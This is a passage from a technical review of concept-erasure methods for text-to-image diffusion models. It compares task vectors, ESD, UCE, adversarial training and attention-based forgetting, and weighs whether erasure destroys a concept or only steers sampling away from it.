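Task-vector negation approaches the same goal from the other side. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, first make the model better at the target. They fine-tune the U-Net on real and synthetic images of the concept, with an empty string as every caption. The difference between the new weights and the old ones is the task vector, and they subtract a multiple of it from the original model:

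$$\tau = \theta_{\mathrm{ft}} - \theta^*, \qquad \theta = \theta^* - \alpha\,\tau$$

A weight that fine-tuning raised from 2.0 to 2.3 has a task vector of 0.3, and with $\alpha=2$ the edited weight is $2.0 - 2(0.3) = 1.4$. The empty captions matter most here because fine-tuning with them raises the unconditional probability of the target's images, so the reverse step should lower it. Lu and colleagues define destruction in terms of that probability.

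For a single small training step, subtracting the fine-tuning update is exactly gradient ascent. Fine-tuning moves the weights by $-\delta\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}$, and subtracting $\alpha$ times that move adds $\alpha\delta\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}$. Over many steps the two methods differ. Fine-tuning lowers the loss, which has a floor, so it stays well behaved however long it runs. The risk comes entirely from the subtraction, which assumes that if moving the weights in one direction makes the model better at churches, moving them in the opposite direction makes it worse at churches and at little else.

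Pham and colleagues first tested the idea on a model of handwritten digits that was small enough to search thoroughly, with a list of eight numbers as its "prompt". They erased the digit 0 in two ways. One edit fine-tuned the model to draw the other nine digits when it received the prompt for 0, and the other subtracted a task vector trained on zeros without any prompt. Then they tried every prompt on a grid and recorded the one most likely to produce a 0. With five values for each number, the grid has $5^8 = 390{,}625$ prompts. At least one prompt on the grid made the fine-tuned model draw a 0 with very high probability. The highest probability they found for the task-vector model was lower at every grid resolution they searched.

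This is the cleanest evidence for the view, since nobody had to guess which prompts to try. But it comes from a toy setting with ten digits, far fewer than the concepts in Stable Diffusion. The search also used a coarse grid of five values per number and varied only the prompt.

On Stable Diffusion, Pham and colleagues found that erasure depends heavily on the edit strength $\alpha$. At moderate strengths, the edited model no longer drew the target when the prompt named it, but a specially learned word embedding still brought it back. At higher strengths, the embedding failed too. An engineer who tests only the concept's name would therefore choose too low a strength. To choose $\alpha$ without relying on the name, Pham and colleagues learned 100 embeddings that made the original model draw the concept, spread over five bands of similarity to the name, and tested the edited model against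 all of them. They learned these embeddings before the edit, whereas a determined user would search for them afterwards. They justify this shortcut by noting that such inputs often work on both the original and the erased model.

They also ran a published prompt that had brought Van Gogh's style back in seven other erased models, and the prompt failed on theirs. But the erasure strengths that produced this resistance could also worsen the model's pictures of unrelated things.

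### Training against the prompts that get through

STEREO and AdvUnlearn keep the prompt in the objective but cover a wider set of prompts. Lu and colleagues describe STEREO as a two-stage method that combines a search for adversarial prompts (inputs that still bring the concept back) with compositional fine-tuning, which is meant to erase the concept while keeping the rest of the model useful. The search extends STEREO beyond the concept's name, because the prompts it finds need not contain that name. *SuMa* (2025), which proposes a rival method, confirms that STEREO withstands a recovery test that defeats RACE, another adversarially trained method, but with some loss of image quality.

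AdvUnlearn runs the search and the erasure as one loop. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, borrow adversarial training from image classification, where developers train a classifier on the inputs that currently fool it. The inner problem looks for the prompt $\hat c$, within a fixed number of changed tokens of the target's name $c$, that makes the edited model behave most like the original model did on $c$:

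$$\hat c = \arg\min_{c'\ \text{near}\ c}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c',t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t)\|_2^2\right]$$

The outer problem then applies the ESD loss to $\hat c$. The two steps alternate because a different prompt usually becomes the most effective one once the weights have changed. ESD alone trains the response to "church", while AdvUnlearn trains the response to whichever nearby prompt currently works best at producing churches.

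Simply combining ESD with adversarial training hurt image quality. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment on erasing explicit content, FID rose from 18.18 with ESD to 26.48 with the adversarial version. They added a retain set of other prompts and a term that penalizes any change in the model's predictions for them. *TEA* (2026) still lists degraded quality and resource-intensive training as drawbacks of the method.

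Zhang and colleagues also found that adversarial training worked better on the text encoder than on the U-Net, and that they could use one hardened encoder in several diffusion models. This is convenient for users but raises a problem for the claim that erasure removes the concept from the weights, because an edit to the text encoder leaves every U-Net weight unchanged, including those in self-attention. The unconditional prediction can then change only if the encoder's output for the empty prompt changes. *TEA* reports that methods which erase in the text encoder are generally more robust to adversarial prompts, so the edits that best resist such prompts may also be the ones that change the U-Net least.

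Diversified Unlearning also trains on a wider set of prompts, but without an adversary. In *A Concept is More Than a Word*, Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026) observe that methods like ESD identify a whole visual concept by one keyword. They replace the keyword with about 20 prompts that put it in context, such as "a work of art of a fox in the style of Kelly McKernan", and train the model's prediction for each prompt towards its prediction for the anchor in the same context. For methods that edit cross-attention directly, they instead mix a small amount of context into the target's embedding. They hypothesize that keyword methods lean towards avoidance and that theirs behaves more like destruction.

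Their main evidence comes from AP, one of the five existing methods they extended. After the plain version of AP had erased ten celebrities, sampling with extra noise brought back faces that an image-reading model scored at 39.63 out of 100 for resemblance. With diversified prompts, the score was 14.94. In a second test, which used prompts that evoke the video-game character Mario without naming him, the score fell only from 38.13 to 33.75. The targets differ, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Still, if the edit had destroyed the concept, it should have helped most when the name was absent, which is where it helped least. This fits the objective, in which every target prompt contains the name, so a model could satisfy the loss completely by changing its response only to prompts with "Mario" in them.

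### Cutting out neurons or components

Most erasure methods adjust weights, and an adjustment can bypass a concept while leaving everything else in place. In *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) delete neurons instead. They regard a concept as stored in the connections between neurons, and they learn a mask that sets chosen neurons to zero and leaves all other weights unchanged. Their model is FLUX.1-schnell, which has 12 billion parameters and learns to predict the direction from noise to image instead of the noise itself.

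Their loss also differs from ESD's. ESD compares predictions at single denoising steps. Zhang and colleagues run the whole sampler from the same starting noise $x_T$ and compare only the finished images. If $y_\theta(c)$ is the picture that weights $\theta$ produce from that noise for prompt $c$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|y_\theta(c)-y_{\theta^*}(\emptyset)\|^2 + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\,\|y_\theta(n)-y_{\theta^*}(n)\|^2$$

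The edited model's image for the target's name $c$ should match the original model's image for an empty prompt $\emptyset$, and its images for neutral prompts $n$ should stay the same. The gradient flows back through every generation step to the mask.

A neuron set to zero is zero for every prompt, including the empty one, so a mask can't contain a condition such as "only when the prompt says Picasso". Someone who downloads the masked model also doesn't get the deleted values, so something has left the weights. It may not be the concept, because the loss still uses the target's name and the mask may have cut the neurons that connect that name to the image.

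The results depend heavily on the kind of concept. After erasure, a vision-language model still detected the target in 1% of the images for art styles, 10% for fictional characters and 43% for objects, a category of small items such as knives. For the unedited model, the rate was 100% for characters and objects but only 37% for styles, so there was much less style to remove. Erasing the same objects with ESD left a detection rate of 78%. Zhang and colleagues describe the erasure as robust, but their adversarial tests covered only explicit content.

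Zhao, Zhang and Yin (2026) claim less for *CoreUnlearn* than the removal of a concept's core, which its name suggests. They train a small auxiliary network to split the concept direction into four components, sorted by whether they change with the starting noise and whether they change when someone perturbs the text embedding. The component they remove is stable across starting noises and sensitive to the text. Fine-tuning pushes this component away from its original value by up to 3% of the concept direction's length and holds the other three in place.

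On ten object classes, CoreUnlearn lowered recognition of the erased class from 90.5% to 9.42%, while recognition of the other classes stayed at 87.8%. On nine art styles, recognition of the erased style fell from 98.9% to 7.85%, while recognition of the others stayed at 95.6%. Zhao and colleagues call this approach "Shallower Erase", in contrast to the "Deeper Erase" of work on robustness, and acknowledge that it leaves the model vulnerable to adversarial prompts. The objective also penalizes any change in the prediction for an empty prompt. Like Hong and colleagues' loss, it is deliberately designed not to destroy the concept. CoreUnlearn is therefore evidence that an edit can precisely target a concept's name, but almost no evidence that erasure removes the concept from the weights.

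### The argument from side effects

Supporters of removal can also point to damage to related concepts as evidence. A network that draws churches presumably uses much of the same machinery to draw castles, towers and old stone houses. An edit that only redirects the word "church" would leave that machinery intact and castles unchanged, while an edit that damages the machinery should make castles worse too. We should therefore be suspicious of an erasure that leaves related concepts unharmed.

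Lu and colleagues' measurements fit this view. After erasure, a classifier still recognised unrelated concepts in 75.0% of images from UCE models, compared with 60.4% for task vectors, 52.8% for STEREO and 52.2% for gradient ascent. The methods that best resisted attempts to bring the concept back did the most harm to unrelated concepts. Lu and colleagues suggest that destroying a concept distorts the model's probabilities more aggressively than avoidance does, and damages nearby concepts too. The images that replace the target give some further support. As the edits grew stronger, gradient ascent and task vectors often settled on one consistent substitute, whereas ESD produced more varied pictures. We would expect a consistent substitute if the prompt still guided the model towards an erased concept, such as churches, but the model could only produce the nearest thing it had left. Lu and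 colleagues concede that an avoidance method can also yield a consistent substitute, and concept ablation is designed to do so by training towards a chosen anchor.

The objection is that general damage to the model would produce the same results. Gradient ascent could lower recognition of unrelated concepts by degrading the whole U-Net. That would also make the model worse at churches, and make it harder to get it to draw one, without removing anything specific to churches. The accuracy figures can't rule this out because they cover unrelated concepts, where shared knowledge should matter least. If anything, large losses there suggest general damage.

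Erasure can also damage related concepts without removing visual knowledge. UCE's edits affect artists whose embeddings are similar to the target's, although they never touch the layers that produce those artists' styles. Bui and colleagues model concepts as a graph and study how erasing one affects the rest. Damage that is worst for concepts near the target may reflect closeness between names as easily as shared visual knowledge.

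Some of the damage is avoidable, which weakens the argument further. Zhao and colleagues ran earlier methods with and without their penalty on changes to the empty-prompt prediction. For concept ablation, the penalty raised accuracy on the other classes from 75.7% to 82.9%, and recognition of the erased class fell further, from 12.4% to 7.24%. So part of the original harm had not contributed to erasure, at least as measured by prompts that name the class. For ESD, the penalty raised accuracy on the other classes from 81.4% to 83.8% but weakened erasure, with recognition of the erased class rising from 9.24% to 15.2%. Pham, Marshall and colleagues also found that leaving some layers out of the task vector preserved unrelated concepts better and kept the resistance to adversarial inputs. The diversified version of AP resisted recovery better than plain AP while doing much less harm to other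 celebrities, which is the opposite of what we would expect if side effects were a sign of removal.

A control would make the argument much stronger. Researchers could subtract a task vector of the same size for French horns and measure how much worse the model gets at churches, castles and golf balls when the prompt is empty. If the church edit hurt churches far more than the horn edit did, and hurt castles more than golf balls, neither general damage nor overlap between names would explain the results.

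## The view that erasure steers sampling around a concept the model keeps

On the opposing view, an edited model can still draw churches but no longer does so in response to the word "church". Lu and colleagues, who give the fullest version of this account, tested seven erasure methods on ten kinds of object and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol, generating more than 100,000 images. They concluded that most existing methods steer the model away from a concept and leave its underlying representation in place.

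They classify ESD and UCE as avoidance methods, but classify STEREO and RECE less confidently. RECE, like UCE, solves directly for new weights, but it also repeatedly searches for embeddings that would regenerate the concept and removes those too. Their claim about "most existing methods" is therefore an extrapolation from three or four methods out of seven, two of them variants of ESD. The extrapolation is reasonable because many later methods keep the same form of objective.

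### Which likelihood has to fall

In their May 2025 preprint, Lu and colleagues described destruction as reducing the likelihood of generating the target concept. In the abstract of the published NeurIPS version, they changed the likelihood to the "unconditional likelihood" and added "potentially removing it entirely".

Under the earlier wording, almost any successful erasure would count as destruction. A model that stops drawing churches for the prompt "church" has become less likely to generate churches, at least for that prompt. The preprint's review of earlier work describes ESD as minimizing the likelihood of generating the concept, although the preprint classifies ESD as avoidance. The word "unconditional" removes this ambiguity because destruction then depends on $p(z_t)$, which the ESD loss doesn't include and UCE can barely change.

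The newer definition is also weaker than its name suggests. An edit that made churches half as common under an empty prompt would count as partial destruction, even if the model still drew them perfectly.

In the published version, Lu and colleagues list four tests: showing the model part of a picture, adding noise during sampling, steering the sampler with a separately trained classifier, and tracing what the model draws as erasure proceeds. All four rely on generated images, and none computes how probable a picture of a church is when the prompt is empty, so they test the definition only indirectly. Assigning a method to one of the two accounts is therefore an inference from the model's behaviour, and it depends on what each account predicts.

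### Why destruction needs a bigger edit

In the published description, destruction lowers the unconditional likelihood "while keeping guidance intact". The single coordinate from the ESD example shows how demanding it is to keep guidance intact. The model predicted 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 for "church", which gave a guided result of 2.45. ESD's edit lowered that result to $-2.05$.

If guidance stays intact, the difference of 0.3 between the two predictions has to stay the same, so a destructive edit must move both predictions together. Lowering each by 0.3 gives

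$$-0.1 + 7.5\times(0.2-(-0.1)) = 2.15$$

This is close to 2.45. Guidance multiplies a change in the conditional prediction alone by 7.5, but it passes on an equal shift in both predictions without amplifying it. Matching ESD's $-2.05$ would require lowering both by 4.5. The unconditional prediction would then be $-4.3$, which makes little sense for noise with variance 1.

A destructive edit doesn't have to match ESD, because the sampler can miss churches without being pushed hard away from them, and small shifts add up over 50 steps. Still, by this arithmetic, gradient ascent and task vectors may need much larger changes in the predictions to get the same effect on the prompt, which would help explain why they do more harm to other concepts. The arithmetic also gives a reason to doubt that either method leaves guidance alone. Lu and colleagues ran gradient ascent for only 60 steps, and for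 10 on English springer spaniels and garbage trucks. If such a short edit stops the name from working, it has probably disturbed the guidance too.

### What the two accounts predict

With an empty prompt, the conditional and unconditional predictions are the same, so the guidance term is zero and no word can trigger a redirection. If erasure only steers the model away from churches, it should still draw them as often as before and restore a noisy photograph of a church equally well. If erasure destroys what the model knows about churches, it should draw them less often and restore the photograph less well.

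In practice, an edit to the conditional prediction will also change the unconditional one, because the same weights produce both. Some methods therefore try to keep the unconditional prediction fixed. ANT, the method in *Set You Straight* (2025), encourages it to stay unchanged throughout sampling, as do the training losses of Hong and colleagues and of CoreUnlearn. A method that succeeds should show no loss on the empty prompt.

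The accounts also differ on inputs that evoke the concept without naming it, such as a photograph of a church with the centre masked out. If the model only avoids the concept, such inputs should be able to bring the church back unless the edit covers them too, whereas if the concept is completely destroyed, none should. Lu and colleagues found that visual context or extra noise could bring back concepts erased with UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u, even with the original prompt. They infer that these models encode the concept and only weakly guide away from it.

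If erasure only steers sampling away from a concept, damage to related concepts should depend on how close their names are to the erased one, rather than on how similar they look, as it should if erasure destroys what the model knows. These predictions are hard to separate in practice because the text encoder learned by matching pictures with words, so concepts that look alike tend to have similar embeddings. Bui and colleagues found that erasing a concept affects only a local region of the concept space, which fits both accounts.

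The measurements by Lu and colleagues don't separate them either, because the three painters were the only closely related concepts they tested. For each erased concept, they used the other twelve as controls, with ten images of each, so the controls for "church" included parachutes and tench, a kind of fish.

They also point out that nobody has settled how erasing a concept should affect related ones. Should erasing Van Gogh's style also erase the related style of Edvard Munch? If so, must erasing Munch's style also affect Van Gogh's? Until someone defines where a concept ends, we can't tell whether weakening Munch's style while erasing Van Gogh's is unintended damage or part of thorough erasure.

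### What the model should draw instead

A small example shows why the replacement image might carry information. Suppose all pictures are churches, castles or something else, with unconditional probabilities of 1%, 1% and 98% in the original model, and their fits to the prompt "church" are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.001. If the sampler followed the guidance formula exactly with a scale of 3, each kind's share of the output would be proportional to its unconditional probability times its fit cubed. That product is $0.01\times0.9^3 = 0.00729$ for churches and $0.01\times0.1^3 = 0.00001$ for castles.

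| Edit | Churches | Castles | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 0.1% | almost 0% |
| Destruction, churches 100 times rarer | 88% | 12% | almost 0% |
| Destruction, churches 100,000 times rarer | 0.7% | 99.3% | almost 0% |
| ESD with $\eta=1$ | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 100% |

The destruction rows should show a consistent substitute, because the model generates castles once churches have become improbable enough. In the ESD row, the prompt steers sampling away from anything that looks like a church. That leaves a wide range of possible pictures, so the images should vary.

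The second row shows how guidance can hide partial destruction. After the edit, churches appear a hundred times less often with an empty prompt, but the prompt "church" still produces one 88% of the time.

The variety in outputs comes from ESD's objective, though, not from avoidance in general. An edit that instead gives "church" the keys and values of "meadow" should produce meadows every time.

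### Tracing the output as erasure grows stronger

Lu and colleagues tested the prediction about substitutes by tracking how the output changed as they strengthened the edit. At each strength, they generated 25 images per concept, using the erased concept's name as the prompt. They averaged the images' CLIP embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for similar images, and measured how far this average had moved from the original model's.

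The distance grew roughly in proportion to the strength of the edit with gradient ascent and task vectors. It grew less than proportionally with ESD-x and ESD-u, so strengthening those edits beyond a certain point changed the pictures little. On their page for the published version, Lu and colleagues describe this contrast as continuous degradation versus more abrupt transitions.

In an earlier paper on the same question, *Where Do Erased Concepts Go in Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues also measured how widely the images scattered around their average. Under gradient ascent, the images stayed close together even as the original concept disappeared. Under both versions of ESD, they spread out towards the range that the model produces without a prompt. Task vectors also spread them out, but less than ESD did. Lu and colleagues call the consistent substitutes "memory sinks". For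 example, after gradient ascent against English springer spaniels, the model kept drawing one peculiar dog, even in tests designed to bring back the spaniel.

These results match the example above, but I would put more weight on the scatter than on the shape of the distance curves. The methods have no common unit of strength, and stretching the horizontal axis can turn a curve that levels off into a straight line. The scatter at full strength doesn't depend on the scale of that axis.

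Even the scatter reflects ESD's objective more than what the model retains. A model that has learned ESD's training target well will produce varied pictures without churches, regardless of what its weights still encode.

Lu and colleagues caution that avoidance can also yield a consistent substitute. This matters here because they compared only gradient ascent, task vectors and the two versions of ESD, leaving out the methods most likely to break the pattern, which redirect the target to a specific anchor. Even for UCE, which they used in other tests, they chose an empty prompt as the anchor. Adding concept ablation with "cat" as the anchor for "Grumpy Cat" would have shown how often a consistent substitute appears without any destruction.

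### Did the substitute already exist?

If the sampler falls back on the nearest probable picture, that picture should have been probable before the edit. Lu and colleagues checked this for four concepts. They took pictures of the substitute from the edited model and learned two text embeddings to reproduce them, one in the original model and one in the edited model. With each embedding they generated 100 images from the same starting noises and measured their average distance from the substitute in CLIP space, where a smaller distance means a more faithful reproduction.

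| Erased concept | Original model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 4.79 | 6.12 |
| Thomas Kinkade | 4.35 | 4.06 |
| English springer spaniel | 2.58 | 6.81 |
| Garbage truck | 2.76 | 3.87 |

They call the results comparable and conclude that the substitutes were very likely already in the model before the edit. The edit doesn't seem to have created them, since the original model reproduced three of the four more faithfully than the edited one.

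But a learned embedding can make a model draw something it would almost never draw unprompted, which is why researchers use them to look for erased concepts. An embedding that produces the substitute therefore shows only that the original model could draw it, not that it was likely to. The spaniel result raises another problem. If the peculiar dog had become the edited model's default output, we would expect that model to reproduce it at least as reliably as the original, but it did much worse.

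### Methods that fit neither account neatly

Lu and colleagues name task vectors, STEREO and MACE as exceptions to their division. These methods behave differently with visual context than with optimized prompts. MACE doesn't appear among their results, so they may have meant RECE.

STEREO resisted searches for prompts that would bring back the erased concept. But when Lu and colleagues had the original model run the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the STEREO-edited model run the rest, the final image showed the concept in 21.2% of cases, compared with 3.2% when the original model ran only the first 5. STEREO's training on many prompts can block most ways of reaching the concept through text without making the model much worse at generating its images. On that reading, STEREO teaches the model to avoid the concept across a much wider range of prompts, and a test that used only text would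 mistake this for destruction.

Pham and colleagues designed task vectors to lower the unconditional probability of a concept directly. But Lu and colleagues report that a task-vector model that resisted learned embeddings could still fill in a recognizable *Starry Night* when they masked part of the painting. On CLIP scores for the masked region, where a higher score means a closer match to the erased concept, task vectors scored 25.9, against 24.8 for gradient ascent and 23.9 for ESD-u.

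The earlier paper by Lu and colleagues gives the same three averages for different methods, with 24.81 for task vectors, 23.92 for gradient ascent and 25.91 for ESD-u. One of the two tables probably has its columns mixed up. In the earlier paper, gradient ascent inpaints worst, ESD-u inpaints best and task vectors fall between them, as the two accounts would lead us to expect. The classifier results in the later paper weakly support that order. The classifier recognised the concept in 61.7% of inpainted images for gradient ascent, 66.8% for task vectors and 68.5% for ESD-u. The recognisable *Starry Night* remains as an example, but the averages don't establish that task vectors are a mixed case.

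The CLIP scores on unerased concepts, which measure side effects, are also swapped between the two papers. The earlier paper reports 30.72 for task vectors and 29.41 for ESD-u, while the later one reports 29.4 for task vectors and 30.7 for ESD-u. Here the classifier results match the later paper, in which task vectors do more damage.

ESD-u belongs among the mixed cases too, although Lu and colleagues count it as avoidance. Learned embeddings brought the concept back in about a third of ESD-u's images, compared with about two thirds for ESD-x and 6% for task vectors. ESD-u and ESD-x share a loss and differ only in the weights they train, so the loss alone doesn't determine which account fits a method.

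### A rival explanation from the prompts

Lu and colleagues also mention dividing the methods by whether they depend on a prompt. They write that task vectors and gradient ascent learn from images alone, while ESD and UCE start from the concept's name. Perhaps prompt-based methods tend towards avoidance and the others towards destruction. They leave open whether a prompt-based method could also achieve destruction.

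Lu and colleagues' own implementation of gradient ascent doesn't fit this division. It reverses the sign of the ordinary training loss on 500 generated images per concept and their prompts. Their main example of destruction therefore trained on captioned images and had the same loophole as loss maximization, so its resistance to recovery must have another cause. Possibly the damage spreads easily beyond the caption because the model has no specific prediction to match. That would fit their decision to keep training short because longer runs easily break the whole model.

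The open question about prompts has at least a partial answer in theory. A developer could train the empty-prompt prediction towards the unconditional target in ESD's original derivation and lower the prediction for "church" by the same amount. This loss would depend on the concept's name throughout, but it would still be designed to destroy the concept.

### One scale or two

The guidance formula suggests that an edit can change either or both of two separate quantities, $\log p(z_t)$ and $\log p(c\mid z_t)$, and that a change in one doesn't reduce the change in the other. Gradient ascent on captioned images probably changes both. By the published definition, it would then be neither pure destruction, because guidance hasn't stayed intact, nor pure avoidance, because churches have become rarer. Lu and colleagues often write that a method "leans" towards one account, which suggests a single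 scale from avoidance to destruction. A position on that scale can't describe gradient ascent, because we would need to know how far each quantity moved.

Lu and colleagues allow that future methods may require new conceptual models, and some cases already fit their current two poorly. One is ANT, which *Set You Straight* describes as staying aligned with the original model through the noisier part of sampling and turning away from the concept only below a certain noise level. If ANT were used to erase churches and the model were given a partly denoised image of one, the church's survival could depend on the noise level at that point. Whether the model avoids churches therefore differs from step to step.

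An edit can even suppress a concept while making it more probable unconditionally. Take the single coordinate again and suppose that an edit raises the prediction for an empty prompt from 0.2 to 0.8, further towards churches than the word itself used to reach. The prediction for "church" stays at 0.5. The sampler then computes

$$0.8 + 7.5\times(0.5-0.8) = -1.45$$

The prompt now steers sampling away from churches, as if the user had typed "church" into the negative prompt. With an empty prompt, the model would generate more churches than it did before the edit.

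## The view that cutting the link between word and image is enough

A company that sells pictures made from text prompts may not care what its model could draw under unusual conditions. If a customer types "church" and gets a meadow, the edit has worked. On this view, avoidance is the right goal for erasure, and making churches improbable under every input only makes the model worse at drawing related things, such as castles.

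### Forgetting as a broken association

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) define concept forgetting in *Forget-Me-Not* as "the disentanglement of concept prompts and visual contents", and contrast it with machine unlearning, which tries to delete particular training data. They aim to remove only the association so that the model keeps as much of its other ability as possible.

Their method works on the attention maps. It takes a few pictures of the target, adds noise, and runs the U-Net on them with a prompt that names the target. Fine-tuning then pushes the maps for the target's name towards zero:

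$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{a}\left\|a^{[n]}\right\|^2$$

The sum runs over the cross-attention maps $a$, and $n$ marks the positions of the target's name in the prompt. The loss doesn't include the noise prediction. As few as 35 steps are enough, which takes about 30 seconds.

Suppose one region of a picture gives a weight of 0.7 to "church" and 0.3 to the rest of the prompt, and their values are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The layer outputs $(0.7,0.3)$ for that region. If fine-tuning cuts the weight on "church" to 0.1, the other weight rises to 0.9, because the softmax makes the weights sum to 1, and the output becomes $(0.1,0.9)$. The value for "church" may still be $(1,0)$, but it now contributes little to the output.

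This kind of forgetting makes most sense when the concept itself is harmless and there is no reason to make the model worse at drawing it. Stable Diffusion consistently produced pictures of dogs for the prompt "a photo of a mango", which Zhang and colleagues attributed to all the pets named Mango on the internet. A negative prompt against dogs would not help, because people also name their cats Mango. Forget-Me-Not broke the connection between the phrase and the pets, and the prompt then produced pictures of the fruit.

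But Zhang and colleagues don't apply their definition consistently. They reject a simpler method, deleting the name's embedding from the vocabulary, because a learned embedding can bring the concept back and so, they argue, the model hasn't forgotten anything. Yet deleting the embedding does separate the prompt from the visual content, which is all their definition requires. Their other objection is better. Names share tokens, so deleting one person's name can break the name of someone with the same surname.

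Their measure of forgetting fits the definition well. They learn an embedding that reproduces pictures of the concept, once in the original model and once in the edited one, and compare each with the embedding of the concept's name. The similarity fell from 0.916 to 0.684 for Van Gogh and from 0.972 to 0.899 for zebras, so the embedding that reproduces the pictures is further from the name in the edited model. The score doesn't measure whether the learned embedding still draws a good zebra. It also has no threshold for forgetting, and "apple" in the unedited model scored 0.696, lower than the supposedly forgotten zebra.

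Kumari and colleagues are more careful in their claims. They say their method prevents the model from generating the target "given its text condition". They acknowledge that a distant prompt may still produce the concept, that anyone with the weights can train it back in, and that someone without access to them might find a working prompt by repeated search. They do write in one place of ablating the concept from the model weights, but in that passage they are contrasting their method with interventions during sampling.

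### The case for stopping there

One argument for the narrower aim is that going further can do more damage to the rest of the model's abilities. Zhang and colleagues ran Forget-Me-Not on the cross-attention layers alone and on the whole U-Net. Both versions could remove the target, but the second tended to ruin the model's general ability in fewer steps, and with broccoli as the target the model collapsed before it had finished forgetting. A loss made of attention maps may be an especially poor way to train the other layers, so the comparison doesn't show that every edit to them is as harmful. Still, it is consistent with the greater damage to unrelated concepts that Lu and colleagues measured for gradient ascent, task vectors and STEREO.

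Cutting the link is sometimes enough to solve the problem. Kumari and colleagues took eight captions for which Stable Diffusion tended to return a near copy of a training image. On average, 60.1% of the pictures from these captions closely matched the memorized image. They trained the model to answer each caption with the more varied pictures that paraphrases of it produced, and the rate fell to 0.3%. Some paraphrases also produced the copy, so they had to target three of those for each image as well. This result would satisfy a company worried about handing out copies, even though the pictures may still be recoverable from the weights.

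An artist who opts out may want something similar. The illustrator Greg Rutkowski was one of the four artists whose styles Kumari and colleagues ablated. If he objects to strangers typing his name to get substitutes for his work, cutting the link ends that use. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes a legal parallel in search engines. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that Google should stop showing certain results to people in the EU who search for a person's name, but did not necessarily have to delete the underlying information.

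The parallel does not hold for an artist who objects to the training itself. The opt-out that Kumari and colleagues call for would cover any image a creator has made, so it sounds more like a claim about data than about names. Bogen and colleagues point out that suppressing outputs may not be a relevant remedy when the complaint is about the use of data without consent. Kumari and colleagues argue from principle, which does not settle the empirical question of which complaint is more common among artists.

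### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Bogen and colleagues distinguish two goals that people often conflate as unlearning. Removal means eliminating the influence of chosen training data, most reliably by training a new model without that data. Suppression means making certain outputs less likely, by editing a trained model or putting a filter around it. Removal works on identifiable pieces of data, such as one picture of Spiderman. The general concept of Spiderman is a pattern the model has learned across many pictures, and no list of files matches it exactly. Someone would have to decide, for example, whether photographs of people in Halloween costumes belong on the list.

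In these terms, gradient ascent and ESD are both suppression, because both start from a trained model and change what it produces. This strengthens the case for avoidance, since destruction may make a concept harder to bring back but gives no better guarantee that the influence of an artist's paintings is gone.

Removing images from the training data can also fail to give people the result they want. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contain no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but they do contain personal photographs in which he appears, such as some from Disney World. The prompt "Mickey Mouse" still produces pictures that resemble him. Someone who wants no pictures of Mickey Mouse may therefore still need suppression after removing the obvious files. Because he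 appears in the photographs, the example is not evidence that a model can draw a character absent from its training data.

They conclude that in many cases suppression seems to be what interested parties "really care about". This is a judgement about law and policy, and they doubt that suppression can ever be complete. An edit or filter broad enough to block every infringing image of Spiderman would probably also block parodies and other superheroes in similar colours. Suppression therefore has to be judged by how well it works for a particular use.

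### When users supply only text

This view should be easiest to defend for a hosted service, where customers type prompts and never see the weights. In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) erased everyday categories such as airplanes and used an object detector to measure how often they still appeared. With plain prompts that named the category, the only case these edits are trained on, the rate was 26.5% for ESD and 18.5% for UCE, compared with 96.1% for the unedited model. With prompts optimized to get past the edits, the rates rose to 66.7% for ESD and 36.9% for UCE. Receler, a method that includes adversarial training, stayed at about 15% on both kinds of prompt.

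Ordinary paraphrases are also a problem for this view. Fuchi and Takagi (2025), in *Erasing with Precision*, had a language model write prompts that evoke a concept without naming it, and kept those that made the original model draw it. One of their examples for Van Gogh describes a lone oak under a swirling starry night. They scored each image from 0 to 1. An image gets 0 if the erased concept is detected in it, and otherwise scores higher the more it resembles what the original model produced.

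| Method | Styles, named | Styles, paraphrased | Objects, named | Objects, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.974 | 0.190 | 0.579 | 0.495 |
| Concept ablation | 0.928 | 0.215 | 0.501 | 0.279 |
| ESD | 0.953 | 0.178 | 0.485 | 0.302 |
| UCE | 0.962 | 0.333 | 0.835 | 0.579 |

The named and paraphrased columns aren't on quite the same scale, because Fuchi and Takagi compare captions of the images for the first and the images themselves for the second. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Forget-Me-Not scored 0.676 by the same measure on paraphrases for copyrighted characters such as Pikachu. Artists' styles seem to be especially easy to reach without the name. Among all 11 methods, SDD had the best score on paraphrased styles, 0.578, but it had damaged the model so badly that its pictures matched ordinary prompts only about a third as well as the original model's.

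Defenders of avoidance have several replies. Kumari and colleagues suggest ablating each troublesome phrase once someone finds it, as they did with "starry night painting". Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*, try to cover the phrases in advance. They have a language model list variants such as "gothic church" and "church tower", encode each one, and train on random mixtures of the results:

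$$e_c = \sum_i w_i e_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so a mixture always lies between the listed phrases. Apart from a little optional noise, training therefore covers the gaps in the list but nothing beyond it. Li and colleagues also use reference pictures of the concept. They warn that with earlier methods that did this, the model may pick up a shape or pose and then suppress unrelated things that share it. Edits based only on text are less prone to this problem.

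A hosted service can also add a filter. Fuchi and Takagi note that deployed services commonly use filters, although these block some acceptable content and miss some unacceptable content. With a filter in place, the edit has to handle only ordinary requests, where its advantage is that the customer gets a picture instead of a refusal.

The boldest defense of this view is to accept that paraphrases can still produce the erased concept. A customer who describes a swirling night sky and gets one has not exploited Van Gogh's name. This position is coherent when the aim is to protect a living artist's name, but much less so when the aim is to remove an object. Someone who wants no churches in a children's picture service will still object if a customer gets one by asking for a stone building with a steeple.

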